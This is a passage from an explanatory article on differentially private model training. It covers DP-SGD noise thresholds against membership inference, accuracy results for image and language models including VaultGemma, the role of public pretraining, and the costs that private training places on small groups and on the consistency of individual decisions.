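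The proof assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update and knows the size of each batch and the sum of everyone else's clipped gradients at each step, which they can subtract. It also assumes that Alice's gradient has the full length C. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to these assumptions and not to DP-SGD as such. For independently sampled batches they proved a similar result, with the bound on κ multiplied by about 0.63.

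### What the noise bound means for accuracy

Ertan and van Dijk also trained models with σ set exactly at the threshold. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes over the shuffled data.

| Batch size | σ at the threshold | Accuracy without noise or clipping | Accuracy with both | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% | 38.8 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% | 17.6 |
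| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% | 6.2 |

They conclude that the noise floor already damages accuracy badly. But the gap shrinks as the batch grows, even though σ rises, because the noise in the average gradient is σC divided by the batch size. They also chose the step size and other settings for training without noise, then reused them for private training. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, a large text model's accuracy with batches of 128 was 74.7% after one pass through the data, 53.9% after ten and 82.6% after 25. These erratic results suggest that the settings were part of the problem.

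Other researchers have reached much higher accuracy with far more noise. In 2022 Soham De and others at DeepMind trained an image network on CIFAR-10 to 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8, using batches of 4,096 and a σ of about 3, roughly ten times the threshold for batches of 128. So the experiments at the threshold show how much accuracy one training recipe loses to noise, and the theorem doesn't imply losses that large.

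The threshold is also too low to matter for most developers, because anyone who wants a single-digit ε already needs a σ well above it. When σ is below the threshold, the theorem by itself shows only that ε is at least about 1, but exact accounting for the CIFAR-10 run with batches of 128 gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25.

Nobody else seems to have published a direct reply, but the same two researchers have since worked out what happens above the threshold. They replaced shuffling with random allocation, which puts each record into one randomly chosen batch per pass. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) gives conditions under which one pass is nearly perfectly private. In its example, with σ = 1 and about 11.4 million records split into 1.14 million batches, the two error rates always add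 up to at least 0.99. But each batch holds only about ten records, so for a model with a million parameters, the noise in the average gradient would be about 100 times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows.

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, then found a simple formula. With M steps per pass and E passes, no attacker who starts with even odds is right more often than

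1/2 + (1/4)·√((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

For M = 1,000 and σ = 1, this is 51% after one pass and 61% after 100 passes. For a single pass with many steps, its recommended σ is at most about √2 times the smallest sufficient σ, so the January 2026 threshold is close to the true one.

A cap on the attacker's average accuracy is a weaker guarantee than a small ε. With a million steps and one pass over the data, σ = 0.31 keeps the attacker's average accuracy below 55%, but ε is about 6 at δ = 10^-6 because an unlucky draw of noise can make Alice's batch stand out.

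Ertan and van Dijk also computed the exact accuracy of the best attack, and from it the least noise that any accounting based only on M, E and σ can certify. It was 13% to 20% below the formula's value in their main experiments, and using it raised the accuracy of their trained models by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. It matched the best published accounting to within 0.06 points, so better accounting can offer almost no further improvement for this way of sampling and measuring privacy. They also built a loss and an optimiser for which the final model alone leaks as much as the worst case, as with Annamalai's loss.

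### Image models

In 2019 Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans trained logistic regression and small neural networks with several private methods, in one of the first careful comparisons. They concluded that the privacy guarantees were meaningless when the models lost little accuracy, and that strong guarantees made the models useless.

On CIFAR-10, where the protected record is one photograph, good networks trained without privacy classify about 95% of the test photographs correctly. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 73% at ε = 8, using layers trained on public photographs. In 2021, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh reached 69.3% at ε = 3 with no public data. They replaced the lower layers with a ScatterNet, a fixed mathematical transform that detects edges and textures and learns nothing from the data. This beat ordinary private networks of the time, which suggested that those networks were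 using their privacy budget to learn features that a designer could specify in advance.

De and others then showed that ordinary networks could do better with very large batches, group normalisation instead of batch normalisation, and gradients averaged over several altered copies of each photograph before clipping. The averaging uses no extra privacy budget because the copies all come from one record. In 2023 Xinyu Tang and others pretrained a network on images generated by random processes, which contain nobody's data, and reached 72.3% accuracy at ε = 1.

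| Year | Researchers | ε | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Help from outside the private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Abadi and colleagues | 8 | 73% | Public photographs |
| 2021 | Tramèr and Boneh | 3 | 69.3% | Hand-designed features |
| 2022 | De and others | 8 | 81.4% | None |
| 2023 | Tang and others | 1 | 72.3% | Randomly generated images |

Two results from Rao and colleagues (2026) don't belong in the table because their proof seems to leave the private inputs unprotected. They report 88.2% accuracy at ε = 4, which would be a large improvement, and accuracy close to that of a non-private model on handwritten digits at ε = 0.5.

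CIFAR-10 may be a poor guide to accuracy on the data people most want to protect. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) point out that its photographs of everyday objects look nothing like medical scans, and that results from different papers can't be compared because the papers use very different public data. They propose also testing on chest X-rays and retina photographs, at ε values of 1, 3, 5 and 8, with separate rankings for different amounts of public data. Their X-ray dataset has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, about 3.5 each, so a privacy guarantee for each image gives weaker protection to a patient with several images.

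### Language models

Researchers can now predict, before training, how much privacy will raise a language model's loss. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, and used the results to fit a function that predicts loss from model size, number of steps and the noise in the average gradient. To plan a run, a developer lists combinations of model size, batch size and steps that need the same amount of computation, calculates the noise each combination needs for the chosen ε, and picks the combination with the lowest predicted loss.

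The best configuration for private training differs greatly from the best one for ordinary training, and the best model size is typically at least ten times smaller. Good private configurations reached loss and privacy similar to the baselines' with 5 to 100 times less computing. More computing usually improves an ordinary model if the developer has plenty of text, but in private training it sometimes brings almost no improvement unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε.

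Google used a refined version of this method to plan *VaultGemma*, and the predicted loss was within 1% of the model's final loss. To reach ε ≤ 2 for each 1,024-token sequence, Google used about 518,000 sequences per step, which 2,048 chips processed in 64 rounds. Over 100,000 steps, that comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the data.

The batch had to be that large to limit the noise in the average gradient. With σ = 0.61, the length of this noise is about 4% of the clipping limit C. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, it would be about 19 times C. A smaller batch would allow a slightly smaller σ, but not nearly small enough to make up for this, because ε rises very quickly once σ is small.

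The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

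Google's team describes this as the level of non-private models from about five years earlier. GPT-2 was released in 2019 and trained on roughly 10 billion tokens, so the private model needed over a thousand times as much text to match it. Privacy explains only part of the gap to Gemma 3, which also has a newer design and training recipe.

The relative gap is widest on recalling facts. This is expected, because a fact that appears in only a few sequences is hard to distinguish from the private details that the noise is meant to hide. More data helps the model learn facts that appear in many sequences, but facts that remain rare are still hard to learn.

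### What closed part of the gap

Large batches help small models too. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, a 2026 study of optimisers (rules for turning gradients into updates), the best batch size was 15 to 300 times larger with privacy than without, for the same number of passes over the data. For a language model with 30 million parameters, the choice of optimiser mattered much less under privacy. At their best batch sizes, the four optimisers ended within 0.25 of each other in loss, whereas without privacy Muon, a recent optimiser, beat plain gradient descent by 0.9.

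Public pretraining has helped more than any change to private training itself. The model learns general features from data that nobody is trying to protect, so private training only has to adjust them. De and others fine-tuned a publicly pretrained network on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network reached 83.8% accuracy at ε = 0.5 and 86.7% at ε = 8. The latter was about four points below the best non-private result of the time.

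Language models also benefit from public pretraining. In 2022 Da Yu and others privately fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a public language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 87.8% of the time at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy. They trained only a small set of added parameters, which shortens the noise vector and saves memory. But Xuechen Li and others found that year that privately fine-tuning all the parameters could work about as well, and that larger pretrained models did better despite their longer noise vectors. After pretraining, the number of parameters seems to matter much less than the worst-case formula implies, perhaps because fine-tuning moves the model in only a few important directions.

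Pretraining helps less when the public data don't resemble the private data. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares several starting points for private training on chest X-rays, including random parameters, networks pretrained on public natural images and a network pretrained on other X-rays. The kind of image mattered more than the pretraining method. Because the other X-rays also came from patients, one version of that network was pretrained on them privately, at ε = 7.93 for each X-ray. This guarantee is separate from the one for patients in the later dataset.

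### Is public web data private?

Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini argued in a 2024 position paper that developers shouldn't call a model private just because it was fine-tuned privately. The web contains people's phone numbers, photographs and old forum posts, often without their knowledge, and someone who posted a comment for a few friends didn't agree to have a language model repeat it. They warned that calling such models private could make people trust differential privacy less. They also argued that the benchmarks overstate the benefit of public pretraining, because their "private" photographs resemble the public ones. And since the largest pretrained models run only on a company's servers, people may have to send that company their private data to use them.

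The VaultGemma team makes a similar case for training privately from the start. A model may have memorised personal details before private fine-tuning begins, and fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove them. This matters most when anyone can download the parameters and probe them.

There is also a good argument for pretraining on data that the formal guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee still holds for the data it does cover, and a hospital's scans may be far more sensitive than anything in the pretraining data. If pretraining raises accuracy enough for the hospital to use ε = 1 instead of 8, its patients are better protected. A developer can state which data the guarantee covers and choose pretraining data they have clear permission to use, though that usually means less data.

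Mokhtari and colleagues add a check for anyone who relies on public data. Some pretrained models can classify images without any training on the private data, which amounts to ε = 0. If a model fine-tuned on the private data at ε = 3 is no more accurate than that, the developer did not need to use those data.

### Who pays for the privacy

Private training can reduce accuracy much more for small groups than it does on average. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for classes and groups with few records. Their model for classifying faces by gender was less accurate on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones, and private training widened the gap.

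Clipping and noise, the two parts of DP-SGD, both hurt small groups. Clipping shrinks long gradients most, and records that the model handles badly tend to have long gradients. In the earlier example with 90 people at 0 and 10 people at 10, clipping moved the answer from 1 to 0.11, and almost all of the harm fell on the ten. Noise hurts small groups because, as with private averages, it stays the same size when there are fewer people to outweigh it. Some of this harm is unavoidable, because hiding one person in a group of 100 also blurs what the group has in common.

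Private training can also make individual decisions arbitrary. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, studied how often a decision would change if the developer trained again on the same data with fresh noise. For output perturbation with a linear classifier, they gave an exact formula. The probability of a "yes" for input x is

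p = Φ(w·x / (s‖x‖)),

where w is the model before noise, s is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Two models trained separately disagree about that person with probability 2p(1 − p).

On the census data at λ = 10^-2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-5, s is about 0.21. If the model without noise gives someone with an input of length 1 a 55% chance of being a high earner, two private models would classify that person differently 29% of the time. If the chance is 65%, they would differ less than 1% of the time. At ε = 1, they would practically never differ in either case.

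In one experiment with artificial data, Kulynych and colleagues trained 5,000 logistic regression models by objective perturbation. Every model was at least 72% accurate, but for some inputs half of them predicted one class and half the other. Without noise there was a single best model, so the disagreement came entirely from the noise added for privacy. On real data from finance, healthcare and image classification, disagreement rose as ε fell, and average disagreement could differ between demographic groups.

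If a bank turned down a loan because of such a model, the random seed used in training might be the best explanation it could give. Kulynych and colleagues advise developers to retrain many times and measure the disagreement before using a model for decisions about individuals. The number of retrainings needed grows only logarithmically with the number of people checked, so this is often feasible. But publishing the results would use some of the privacy budget, as would averaging many private models to make decisions more stable.
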